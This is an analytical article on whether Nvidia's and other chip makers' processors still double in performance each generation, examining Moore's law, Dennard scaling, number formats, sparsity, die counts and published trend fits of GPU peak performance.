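# Are Nvidia, Apple and other chip makers still doubling computing performance each generation?

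## The argument and the terms it depends on

Computer chips have been getting faster for about sixty years, and for much of that time buyers could expect a new processor to do roughly twice the work of the one it replaced. Many engineers think this growth has slowed since the mid-2000s. People who doubt it tend to point to Nvidia, whose chips run most of the world's artificial intelligence, or to Apple, which designs the processors in its own phones and computers. They argue that if such firms still double performance with each generation of chips, there can't be a general slowdown.

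The best-known version comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In a 2018 speech quoted in The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the chip industry, Huang said that the company's GPUs (graphics processing units, which do many calculations at once) had made simulations of molecules 25 times faster in five years, when Moore's law would have made them 10 times faster. Journalists soon called the trend "Huang's law". In January 2025, Huang again described Nvidia's systems as "progressing way faster than Moore's Law" (Fanatical Futurist, 2025). Huang has also said that "Moore's law is dead", a remark that *Quote of the day by Jensen Huang* (Wilson, 2026) revived in August. The two statements are compatible, because Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip and Huang's boast is about speed on chosen tasks. Much of the disagreement over a slowdown comes from switching between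 these two measures.

Written out, the argument from the leading firms has four premises:

1. The leading makers' chips still roughly double in performance each generation.
2. The generations are not getting longer.
3. The gain reflects better technology, and not only more silicon, more power, more money or narrower numbers.
4. These firms represent computing as a whole.

It concludes that there is no general slowdown. The opposing argument runs:

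1. The number of transistors on a typical processor no longer doubles every two years.
2. Shrinking a transistor no longer makes it faster at no cost in power, as it did until about 2006.
3. The chips that still double do so largely by using more silicon, power and money and fewer bits per number, and none of these can continue indefinitely.
4. Those chips serve a narrow class of work, and most other computing gains much less.

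Its conclusion is that progress in computing as a whole has slowed. Someone could consistently accept the first two premises of both arguments, so the disagreement is about where the gains come from and how far they spread. Premise 2 of the first argument is easy to overlook, but it matters because progress slows if generations stretch from two years to four, even if performance still doubles each generation.

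### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one piece of silicon. Adding components spreads the price of the silicon and its packaging across more of them, but past a certain point so many circuits come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore noted that this number had been doubling roughly every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He mentioned speed only in passing, remarking that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area.

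In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling period to two years. According to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the idea, chip makers then set their development targets by the prediction, which made it partly self-fulfilling. The usual modern version is that the number of transistors (tiny switches used to build circuits) on a chip doubles about every two years.

Sources disagree about whether Moore's law still holds. *Has Moore's Law actually slowed down?*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, applied the law only to transistor counts and found that their growth looked steady on a long-run chart, even though the speed of a single stream of instructions had almost stopped improving. Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, conceded some slowing and estimated a doubling about every three years, as Sims reported in *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead*.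 The newest data favour the law's doubters. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) compared transistor counts from 1975 to 2025 for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, with a two-year doubling, and judged that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". This is good evidence for the opposing argument's first premise, but weaker evidence about GPUs, because their makers can raise the transistor count by selling two pieces of silicon as one product.

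Dennard scaling comes closer to being about speed. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed that an engineer who shrinks every dimension of a transistor by some factor κ, lowers the voltage by the same factor and raises the concentration of impurities in the silicon to match will get a smaller device that behaves like the old one. They built test devices at κ = 5 to check. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) works out what this meant for a typical step of κ = 1.4:

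- κ² as many transistors fit in the same area, which is about twice as many.
- Each one switches κ times as fast, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast.
- The electrical load of each falls to 1/κ, and the square of the voltage falls to 1/κ².

Power per unit of area is the product of these four quantities, κ² × κ × 1/κ × 1/κ², which equals 1. A maker therefore got κ³, or about 2.7 times, as much switching per second from the same area and power. This helps explain why people came to treat Moore's law as a law about speed.

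Scaling broke down because designers could not keep lowering the voltage. Dennard and colleagues had already found that one property does not scale, the current that leaks through a transistor when it is supposed to be off. Lowering the voltage at which the transistor turns on makes this leakage grow steeply, so designers eventually had to stop lowering it. Rambus, a chip technology company, dates the breakdown to 2005–2007. If the voltage in the same product is held constant, power per unit of area rises by κ² instead of staying at 1, so it doubles with each step unless the designer holds back the clock or leaves part of the chip idle.

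Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard's rules, decades of added transistors would have melted the chip. That seems right for the decades before 2006, but afterwards transistor counts kept rising while speed fell behind. The Chip Letter notes that performance on a standard test of single-stream speed has trailed the transistor trend for more than ten years. Neither law, then, implies that computers will get faster. Moore's law concerns how many transistors a maker can afford to put on a chip, and Dennard's concerns what happens to heat and switching time when transistors shrink. How much faster a program runs depends on how designers use the transistors.

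### What a performance figure counts

The usual measure of arithmetic speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is the computer's form of scientific notation. One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, and one PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion. By industry convention, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third counts as two operations.

The figure means little without the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. FP64 uses 64 bits, FP16 uses 16 and FP4 uses four. According to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps data on more than 180 AI chips, formats with more bits are more precise but take more storage and computation, and AI developers have been moving to shorter ones. Modern AI chips do most of their arithmetic in matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia calls these Tensor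 Cores.

As a result, one chip can have half a dozen quite different speeds. NVIDIA lists these speeds for a single Rubin GPU, its current data-centre design. The last column is each dense figure, in TFLOP/s, multiplied by the number of bits.

| Format | Peak per Rubin GPU | Peak × bits |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 33 TFLOP/s | 2,112 |
| FP32 | 130 TFLOP/s | 4,160 |
| FP16 (dense) | 4,000 TFLOP/s | 64,000 |
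| FP8 (dense) | 17,500 TFLOP/s | 140,000 |
| FP4 (dense) | 35,000 TFLOP/s | 140,000 |
| FP4 (sparse) | 50,000 TFLOP/s | – |

Speed grows about 1,500-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, all on the same chip. A company that compares this year's FP4 figure with an older chip's FP16 figure can therefore show a very large gain, much of it from the shorter numbers. The product in the last column corrects for this, at least roughly. The US government calls this product total processing performance (TPP) and uses it to decide which chips need an export licence. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets one threshold at 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. Rubin's step from FP8 to FP4 leaves the product unchanged, since halving the bits accounts for the entire doubling in speed. Its step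 from FP16 to FP8 raises the product by a factor of 2.2, because Nvidia gave FP8 a disproportionately large share of the hardware.

The other adjustment is for sparsity. Nvidia's matrix units can skip multiplications by zero if the numbers follow a fixed pattern, with two zeros in every group of four, and this doubles the quoted peak. "Dense" figures, the only ones the export rule counts, exclude this doubling. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the Blackwell design, has a dense FP16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, but Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, point out that Nvidia advertised 1,979, using a kind of sparsity that they say "no one uses".

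The amount of silicon in a "chip" also varies. A die is one piece of silicon, and a package is what the customer buys, with one or more dies inside. The H100 has one large computing die, while Blackwell and Rubin packages have two each. Nvidia could therefore have achieved part of the jump from the H100 to Blackwell by putting two old dies in one package, and a comparison per die halves the apparent gain. In the plans that Patel and colleagues described in March 2025, Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin, has four dies instead of two and delivers 100 PFLOP/s instead of 50, so its whole gain over Rubin comes from the extra dies. The distinction matters a lot for premise 3, though a customer with a fixed number of slots to fill may not care about it.

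All these are peak figures, the highest rate the arithmetic circuits could reach if they never had to wait. Delivered performance, the speed on a real task, can change at a quite different rate. Language models alternate matrix multiplication with a step called softmax, which needs exponentials, and a separate, much slower circuit computes those. Patel and colleagues calculate that in FP8 on the H100's generation of chips, each step takes about 1,536 clock cycles for the same block of work. Unless a programmer overlaps the two steps, the matrix units are idle half the time, and doubling their speed would shorten the job by only a quarter. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second, also limits delivered performance, because the arithmetic circuits must wait for data to arrive.

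### What counts as a generation

A generation is a chip maker's step from one named chip design to the next. It has no fixed length, and Apple, AMD and Google each follow their own schedule. A new generation may not coincide with a new process node, which is a named version of manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's 3 nm class. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes both Nvidia's and Apple's chips.

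In June 2024 Huang announced a "one-year rhythm" for new Nvidia products, according to Caulfield's *'Accelerate Everything,' NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX* on the company's blog. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia plans faster rollout, lists Blackwell partners* gives the previous schedule as two years and the new sequence as Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026. TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026) extends the plan to Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Rubin and Feynman, the new designs in that list, are still two years apart, and the Ultra versions that fill the gaps are refreshes. Nvidia's generations have therefore become shorter only if a refresh counts as a generation, which weakens the plan's apparently strong support for premise 2.

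Whether Blackwell Ultra is an improvement depends on what it is used for. According to Patel and colleagues, its B300 chip does over 50% more FP4 arithmetic than the original B200 and has more memory, but no more memory bandwidth. Nvidia made room for the extra FP4 circuits by removing many of the FP64 ones. The B300 is therefore a modest upgrade for running language models, but worse than the B200 for physics work that needs 64-bit precision.

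Nvidia has also changed how it counts GPUs. It sells Blackwell in racks of 72 packages under the name NVL72. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* reported that Huang said at the company's March 2025 conference that "Blackwell was named wrong", because each package holds two dies. From Rubin on, Nvidia would count every die as a GPU, so the next rack would be called the NVL144 even though it would still contain 72 packages. Lockwood, who keeps detailed notes on supercomputer hardware, observes that Nvidia was already using the name NVL72 for the Rubin rack in January 2026. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026) confirmed that the company had officially returned to counting packages by that year's March conference. Dividing a rack's performance by the number in its name therefore gives a per-GPU figure that halves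 or doubles when Nvidia changes its counting method.

Because generations differ so much in length, a fair comparison has to convert each gain into a doubling time, the time in which performance would double at a constant rate of growth. If performance grows by a factor g over a period Δt, the doubling time is

T = Δt × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. A chip twice as fast after 24 months gives T = 24 months, as it should. A gain of 1.6× in 12 months falls short of a doubling, but it is the faster pace, with T of about 18 months. A gain of 1.2× in 10 months looks respectable in a yearly product announcement and works out at about 38 months.

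That last case is close to what buyers of ordinary processors expect. Laptop Mag's *Is Moore's Law dead?* (2025), a survey of chip companies, asked whether gains of 20–30% per generation could continue. With a new generation every year, such gains double performance in 32 to 46 months. By the same formula, the tenfold growth in five years that Huang's 2018 comparison attributed to Moore's law is a doubling every 18 months, which is a popular misquotation of the law. The two-year doubling that Moore settled on gives less than sixfold growth in five years, so Huang understated Nvidia's lead over the transistor trend, if speed can be meaningfully compared with transistor counts.

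The doubling time is only as accurate as the two figures used to calculate it, the performance gain and the time between chips. In Lockwood's notes, a Rubin rack has 3.3 times the FP4 performance of a Blackwell Ultra rack, which gives a doubling time of seven months if the two are a year apart. That factor seems to compare Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s, which Nvidia now labels as sparse, with a dense figure for Blackwell Ultra. With Rubin's dense figure of 35 PFLOP/s, the gain is 2.3× and the doubling time is ten months. Measured from the original Blackwell, two years before Rubin, the gain rises to about 3.5× and the doubling time lengthens to 13 months.

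## Peak performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best evidence that leading chips still double in performance each generation. The peak FP16 performance of the company's top chip has risen about 190-fold in ten years, doubling every 15 months on average. Performance in some other formats has risen much more slowly, and the newest chip is slower than the 2022 H100 in 64-bit calculations.

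The table gives peak dense performance in TFLOP/s for the main designs. The FP32 column covers only the ordinary arithmetic units. In the TF32 format, Nvidia's matrix units accept 32-bit numbers but calculate with only 19 of the bits. The FP16 figures are for matrix units, except on the P100, which had none. A dash means the chip has no circuits for that format.

| Chip | Launch | FP32 | TF32 | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
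|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | April 2016 | 11 | – | 21 | – | – |
| V100 | June 2017 | 16 | – | 120 | – | – |
| A100 | May 2020 | 19 | 160 | 310 | – | – |
| H100 | September 2022 | 67 | 490 | 990 | 1,980 | – |
| B200 | March 2024 | 75 | 1,125 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| B300 | August 2025 | 75 | 1,125 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| Rubin | January 2026 | 130 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

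The last three rows come from NVIDIA's specifications for its eight-GPU servers. For the B200 and B300, these list server totals, often with sparsity, so the table shows those totals divided by eight, and by two again where they include sparsity. The older rows come from Epoch AI, which rounds to two digits. The H100's FP8 figure is twice its FP16 figure, the usual ratio when the number of bits halves.

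The dates are inexact. Epoch AI dates the H100 to September 2022, about six months after Nvidia unveiled it, but dates the B200 to the day it was unveiled, so the gap between the two chips is probably understated. Rubin debuted on 5 January 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* put the first shipments in Nvidia's third fiscal quarter. Nvidia also sells the same chip at different speeds. A Blackwell GPU in an NVL72 rack reaches 2,500 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 10,000 in FP4, about 11% more than the B200 in the table.

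The next table gives the gain at each step, with the doubling time in months in brackets. It leaves out the B300, which was only a refresh.

| Step | FP32 | TF32 | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 1.5× (27) | – | 5.7× (6) | – | – |
| V100 to A100 | 1.2× (over 100) | – | 2.6× (25) | – | – |
| A100 to H100 | 3.5× (16) | 3.1× (17) | 3.2× (17) | – | – |
| H100 to B200 | 1.1× (over 100) | 2.3× (15) | 2.3× (15) | 2.3× (15) | – |
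| B200 to Rubin | 1.7× (27) | 1.8× (26) | 1.8× (26) | 3.9× (11) | 3.9× (11) |
| Whole record | 12× (33) | 12.5× (19) | 190× (15) | 8.8× (13) | 3.9× (11) |

At FP16, the narrowest format that all these chips share, performance more than doubled in four of the five steps. The largest jump came when Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores with the V100. Without them, the V100's FP16 peak was 31 TFLOP/s, only about 1.5 times the P100's. The FP16 doubling time is 15 months across all these chips, but 20 months if the record starts at the V100, so that every chip has Tensor Cores.

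The step to Rubin is the only one in which FP16 performance did not double. The gain was 1.8×, or 1.6× against the faster rack version of Blackwell, a doubling time of 26 to 32 months. But in FP8, Rubin is almost four times as fast as the B200 and about nine times as fast as the H100. This comparison uses the same number format throughout and excludes sparsity, so it is the strongest support for premise 1 in Nvidia's specifications. The column for ordinary FP32 units supports premise 1 the least. Their performance barely improved in two of the five steps and took 33 months to double on average.

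### Rubin's advertised fivefold gain

Nvidia launched Rubin with FP4 figures of 50 PFLOP/s for inference (running a finished model) and 35 PFLOP/s for training, which are 5 and 3.5 times Blackwell's 10 PFLOP/s. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported both on the day of the launch without mentioning sparsity, so a reader could easily have taken both for dense figures. In its technical description, Nvidia marked only the 35 as dense. It labelled the 50 "Transformer Engine compute", after the part of the chip that manages low-precision arithmetic, and attributed the speed to "adaptive compression".

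The 50 PFLOP/s figure relies on sparsity. Nvidia's current page for the Rubin rack labels it "Sparse specification" in a footnote, and the company's server page also gives it as a sparse figure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* likewise lists it as "with sparsity". SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put Rubin's dense FP4 performance at 33.3 PFLOP/s, close to the 35 that Nvidia now quotes. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from an engineering conference, adds that the chip skips near-zero values as well as zeros, and that whoever runs the model has to switch this on with a software flag.

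Nvidia's 5× therefore compares a sparse rate with a dense one. Blackwell also has a sparse FP4 rate, 18 PFLOP/s in the server version and 20 PFLOP/s in the faster version, so a fair comparison could use either sparse rates for both chips or dense rates for both.

| Comparison | Rubin | Blackwell | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As advertised (sparse against dense) | 50 | 10 | 5× |
| Dense against dense | 35 | 9–10 | 3.5–3.9× |
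| Sparse against sparse | 50 | 18–20 | 2.5–2.8× |

The sparse comparison gives the smallest gain because sparsity doubles Blackwell's rate but adds only 43% to Rubin's. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia said that most models can use Rubin's version of sparsity without changes or retraining, and showed benchmark results in which the sparse model did about as well as the dense one. If customers find the same, Rubin's sparse rate will be more useful in practice than Blackwell's, which few people used. But those are Nvidia's own tests, and the dense figures don't depend on sparse models performing well. The dense gain of 3.5× is smaller than the advertised one but still well above a doubling, and over the 22 months between the two launches it amounts to doubling about every 12 months.

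### Formats that got slower

In FP64, which many scientific simulations need, Nvidia's peak has fallen. The figures below are again in TFLOP/s.

| Chip | Ordinary FP64 units | FP64 matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 34 | 67 |
| B200 | 37–40 | 37 in hardware, 150 by emulation |
| B300 | 1.25 | 1.25 in hardware |
| Rubin | 33 | 200 by emulation |

The H100 had matrix circuits that doubled its rate for 64-bit (FP64) arithmetic to 67 TFLOP/s. The B200's matrix circuits don't increase its FP64 rate, and the B300 has very little FP64 hardware. Rubin's ordinary units are about as fast at FP64 as the H100's ordinary units. Counting only circuits built for 64-bit numbers, the peak FP64 rate of Nvidia's main chip has halved in a little over three years.

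Whether this is a loss depends on whether emulation counts. Nvidia's newer chips can multiply 64-bit matrices by splitting each number into pieces, running several passes through the low-precision matrix units and combining the results. Nvidia says this is as accurate as true FP64. With emulation, Rubin multiplies 64-bit matrices three times as fast as the H100, but the method doesn't help with other 64-bit work. For that work, Nvidia argues that memory usually limits speed, so extra arithmetic circuits would sit idle, and it projects that real simulation programs will still run faster on Rubin. That may well be right, but it concerns delivered performance, and the chips' peak FP64 performance for general use has been flat since 2022.

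INT8, a format for 8-bit whole numbers that AI developers once used widely to run finished models, has fared worse. By Nvidia's figures, the B200 performs 4,500 trillion dense INT8 operations per second and Rubin only 250 trillion, an 18-fold drop in one generation. Nvidia seems to be moving silicon from formats its largest customers no longer need to FP8 and FP4. This raises the headline figure faster than the chip as a whole improves.

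### The MIT fit

Comparing pairs of chips makes the answer depend heavily on the pair. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, avoided this by fitting trends to 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. The researchers, all at MIT, took peak figures from Nvidia's documents where they could and from hardware databases where they could not. For each format they fitted the curve

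Y = α e^(βt)

where Y is performance and t is the year. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope β, which ordinary linear regression can estimate. The yearly growth rate is then e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β.

| Format | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62% | 1.43 years |
| FP32 | 51% | 1.67 years |
| FP64, chips with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.05 years |
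| FP64, chips with few 64-bit units | 20% | 3.79 years |

These figures exclude sparsity. Including it shortens the doubling time to 1.27 years for FP16 and 1.46 years for FP32. The performance of Nvidia's chips has doubled faster than every two years at 16 and 32 bits, about every two years at 64 bits on the chips built for scientific computing, and much more slowly at 64 bits on its other chips.

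These results depend heavily on some of the study's choices. Del Sozzo and colleagues used the matrix-unit figure for every chip that has one and the ordinary figure for the rest. They treated TF32 as FP32, although TF32 calculates with fewer bits. Chips from before 2016 had no FP16 circuits and handled 16-bit numbers in software, so the study used their FP32 speed in the FP16 series. It also counted a package with two dies as one chip.

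Del Sozzo and colleagues also ran the fit on a smaller set, with at most one chip per year. They picked the GPU with the highest average of its FP16, FP32 and FP64 peaks, provided they could find a launch price. This left 18 chips, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300. Their FP16 peak grew by 69% a year, doubling every 1.32 years. Intel's desktop processors improved only slightly faster in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked.

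The top chips improve faster than the full range because the range includes many small, cheap cards. The L4, which Nvidia released in 2023, has an FP16 peak of 120 TFLOP/s, the same as the V100 had six years earlier. Cards like this pull down the recent end of the trend line. The top chips are therefore a better guide to what Nvidia can build, while the full range better reflects what a typical buyer of its data-centre cards gets. Prices and power use also rose faster for the top chips.

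Both rates are far below the one Nvidia advertises. In 2024 Huang presented a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from the P100 to Blackwell, equivalent to doubling every 0.8 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this comparison uses only five chip designs and compares the P100's 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 with Blackwell's 20,000 TFLOP/s in sparse FP4. In dense FP16, the B200's peak performance is a little over 100 times the P100's.

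### Why Epoch AI finds slower growth

Epoch AI's estimate is much lower than MIT's 62% a year. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, put growth in 16-bit arithmetic performance at 36% a year. Over ten years, performance would multiply by about 22 at Epoch AI's rate and about 125 at MIT's.

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The first is the choice of devices. Epoch AI's data include gaming cards and chips from AMD, Google, Intel, Huawei and others. Epoch AI adds a chip if someone has trained a notable AI model on it, if a large cloud company rents it out for AI work, or if its maker clearly built it for that purpose. A rarely used chip counts as much in the trend as an H100. The second reason is that Epoch AI puts ordinary and matrix units in separate series, while the MIT study pools them.

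Pooling seems to explain most of the gap. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* summarises an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 47 accelerators. It too found a doubling every 2.3 years, and reported a "further 10x" gain from switching from FP32 to FP16 on matrix units. Epoch AI thus treats the switch as a single jump on top of the trend. The MIT study's FP16 series begins with FP32 speeds and ends with matrix units, so its trend includes that jump.

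A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If the chips are spread evenly over a record of T years, a jump of size h in the logarithm of performance, at a fraction p of the way through, raises the fitted slope by

6p(1 − p) × h / T

For a tenfold jump, h is ln 10, or 2.30. Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores in 2017, ten years into the study's 18-year record, so p is 10/18 and the jump raises the slope by 0.19. Adding this to 0.31, the slope for Epoch AI's 36% a year, gives 0.50, or about 64% growth a year, close to the 62% that the MIT study found. The real change was more gradual, since Nvidia kept enlarging the matrix units after 2017, but the calculation suggests that the two groups could get different answers from much the same history.

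The choice of devices appears to matter less, because Nvidia's top chips haven't clearly outpaced Epoch AI's trend on ordinary units. From the P100 to Rubin, their ordinary FP32 peak grew by about 29% a year, compared with 28% in Epoch AI's FP32 trend for all devices. From the P100 to the H100, their ordinary FP16 peak grew by about 33% a year, slightly less than Epoch AI's 36%. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the economists Baily, Byrne, Kane and Soto, who also left out matrix units, found growth of only 23% a year in a large set of GPUs.

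The MIT group defends pooling by arguing that ordinary and matrix units compete for space on the same chip. When Nvidia removes some of one to make room for the other, as it did in the B300, separate series would show a loss and a gain from a single design decision. This is a good reason to pool when measuring how much more arithmetic a chip can do for AI, but pooled figures are a poor basis for a forecast because a maker can introduce matrix units only once. Epoch AI's series is also flawed because it doesn't fully separate the two types of unit. Its FP16 list gives the H100's ordinary rate, 130 TFLOP/s, alongside the B200's matrix rate, 2,200 TFLOP/s.

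The peak performance of Nvidia's best chips has grown by about 51% a year since the V100, doubling every 1.7 years. This rate is a fairer guide to the recent pace than either fit, because every chip from the V100 onwards has matrix units.

### Whether a long fit can show a slowdown

The MIT curve has a single growth rate for the whole period, so it cannot show that the rate has changed, and recent chips have little influence on the estimate. If Nvidia's top chip had improved by 69% a year from 2007 and then not at all for the last three years of the record, a curve fitted to one chip per year would still give growth of about 60% a year, only slightly lower, and a doubling time of about 1.5 years.

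In the MIT study's set of top chips, peak FP64 performance rose from 0.52 TFLOP/s in 2011 to 67 in 2022, doubling about every 1.6 years, and then fell. The fitted trend for the whole period is still 41% growth a year, and the curve accounts for 94% of the variation in the data. At that rate, peak performance would have risen from the H100's 67 TFLOP/s to about 134 by 2024, but that year's B200 offered about 40. The study's rules also exclude the B300 from this series because it has so few 64-bit units, so the largest fall has no effect on the trend. The growth rate alone doesn't show the decline, though Del Sozzo and colleagues report it in their text and expect FP64 growth to weaken.

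A more sensitive test is whether a new chip falls on the old trend. Rubin can be used for this because the MIT study ends with the B300. If peak performance had grown by 69% a year from the B200's level until Rubin's launch, it would have reached about 5,800 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 11,500 in FP8. Rubin's actual peaks are 4,000 and 17,500, about 30% below the trend in FP16 and 50% above it in FP8.

This split also undermines the study's assumption that the FP16 trend can stand in for narrower formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues left out FP8 and FP4 because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. That held for FP8 up to the B300, but Rubin is more than four times as fast in FP8 as in FP16. Nvidia's progress has therefore been greater for customers who can use 8 bits than for those who need 16, and neither format's trend can now stand in for the other's.

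Rubin's weak FP16 gain is not enough to show that growth in 16-bit performance is slowing. FP16 performance grew about as slowly from the V100 to the A100, then faster over the next two generations. Del Sozzo and colleagues still doubt that Nvidia can keep up its past rates. Much of the recent improvement came from using numbers with fewer bits and putting more than one die in a package, and they expect both to bring diminishing returns.

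## What a generational gain is made of

The best-known account of where Nvidia's gains come from is by its chief scientist, Bill Dally. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a 2023 keynote at the Hot Chips engineering conference, he said that a single Nvidia chip had become about 1,000 times faster at running AI models in ten years. *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post by Merritt on Nvidia's blog, gives the four factors Dally multiplied to reach that number. The last column of the table below converts each factor into doublings, which can be added instead of multiplied.

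| Source of gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16× | 4.0 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 3.6 |
| Sparsity | 2× | 1.0 |
| Newer manufacturing (28 nm to 5 nm) | 2.5× | 1.3 |
| Total | 1,000× | 10.0 |

"Complex instructions" are commands that start many multiplications at once, mainly those that drive the matrix units. By this count, better manufacturing accounted for only slightly more than one in every eight doublings. Dally told the conference that "the biggest gain we got was from better number representation", according to an IEEE Spectrum article that StatNano (2023) reposted.

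Dally has since extended this breakdown to Blackwell. Slides on the website of the US National Academies show a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years, with 32× from formats, 3× from manufacturing and a new factor of 2× for die size. The factors for instructions and sparsity are unchanged. Dividing the new factors by the old ones gives the gain from the H100 to the B200, which is 2× from formats, 2× from extra silicon and 1.2× from manufacturing. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a talk in Singapore, Dally again attributed most of the gain to formats, instructions, sparsity and multi-die packaging, and little to manufacturing.

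The figure of 2.5× for manufacturing is probably too low. It seems to count only faster switching and leave out density, as a commenter under Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* objected. The K20X, the 2012 chip at the start of Dally's chart, had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, an elevenfold rise. Matrix units are a design idea, but most of the room for them came from smaller transistors. Dally's list is therefore a good guide to what engineers changed in the design, but not to how much of the gain would have happened if manufacturing had stood still.

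### Huang's law without the formats

According to Merritt, IEEE Spectrum first called this trend "Huang's law", and a Wall Street Journal column popularized the name. The law has no fixed definition. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe it as the peak speed of each Nvidia design in the narrowest format the design supports, so the format changes over time. Huang's 2024 comparison of the P100 with Blackwell works out to 138% growth a year. The highest rate the MIT group found with the format held fixed was 73%, for FP16 with sparsity.

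The group objects that the mixture inflates past progress and is no use for forecasting, because the number of bits can't keep falling. The objection about forecasting is stronger. A customer whose model works just as well with 4-bit numbers does gain by switching to them, but can make that switch only once.

By Dally's factors, the 1,000-fold gain shrinks to roughly 31× (12.5 × 2.5) when number formats and sparsity are excluded. Over ten years that is 41% growth a year, or a doubling every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law. The 12-year gain shrinks to 37.5× when the second die is also excluded, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Epoch AI's trend for 16-bit arithmetic has the same doubling time.

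### Narrower number formats

A circuit multiplies two binary numbers much like long multiplication by hand, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other and adding up the results. Two n-digit numbers therefore need n² one-bit products and about as many small adders, so a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. In a floating-point number, only some of the bits are digits that are multiplied this way. Others hold the exponent, which the circuit only has to add.

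| Format | Digits multiplied | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 2,809 |
| FP32 | 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 |
| FP8 (the version with more digits) | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 |

An FP8 multiplier needs about an eighth as many one-bit products as an FP16 one, yet Nvidia's chips have usually been only twice as fast in FP8, because the multiplier is just one part of the circuit. The wires and registers that feed it carry a fixed number of bits per clock cycle, so halving the bits in each number only doubles the supply of numbers, and the adders that total the products usually work at higher precision. Dally's 16× for going from 32 bits to 8 matches the square rule, but his further 2× for going from 8 bits to 4 is only proportional to the reduction in bits.

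Number formats are now close to their minimum width. A 4-bit number has 16 possible patterns, and FP4 uses them for zero and for plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. That is too coarse for most models by itself, so in Nvidia's version every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which raises the total to 4.5 bits per number. A 2-bit format would have only four patterns and, with the same scaling factor, would take 2.5 bits per number, a saving of 1.8× rather than 2×. The multiplier circuit is also already so small that shrinking it further would free little space. Some researchers have built models whose stored weights use only one or two bits, so 4 bits may not be the limit. But going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and at most two remain. Rubin's narrowest format is FP4, the same as Blackwell's.

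### Matrix units and sparsity

An ordinary arithmetic unit uses most of its energy on things other than arithmetic. In slides presented to the Association for Computing Machinery in 2022, Dally put the energy of one 16-bit multiply-and-add at 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching the instruction and its inputs takes many times that. A matrix unit reduces this overhead by doing a block of arithmetic for one instruction. The first Tensor Core, in the V100, multiplied two 4×4 blocks in a clock cycle, which takes 64 multiply-and-adds but only 32 input numbers, because each number is used in four products. For blocks of size k × k, the circuit performs k³ multiply-and-adds on 2k² inputs, or k/2 for every number it reads.

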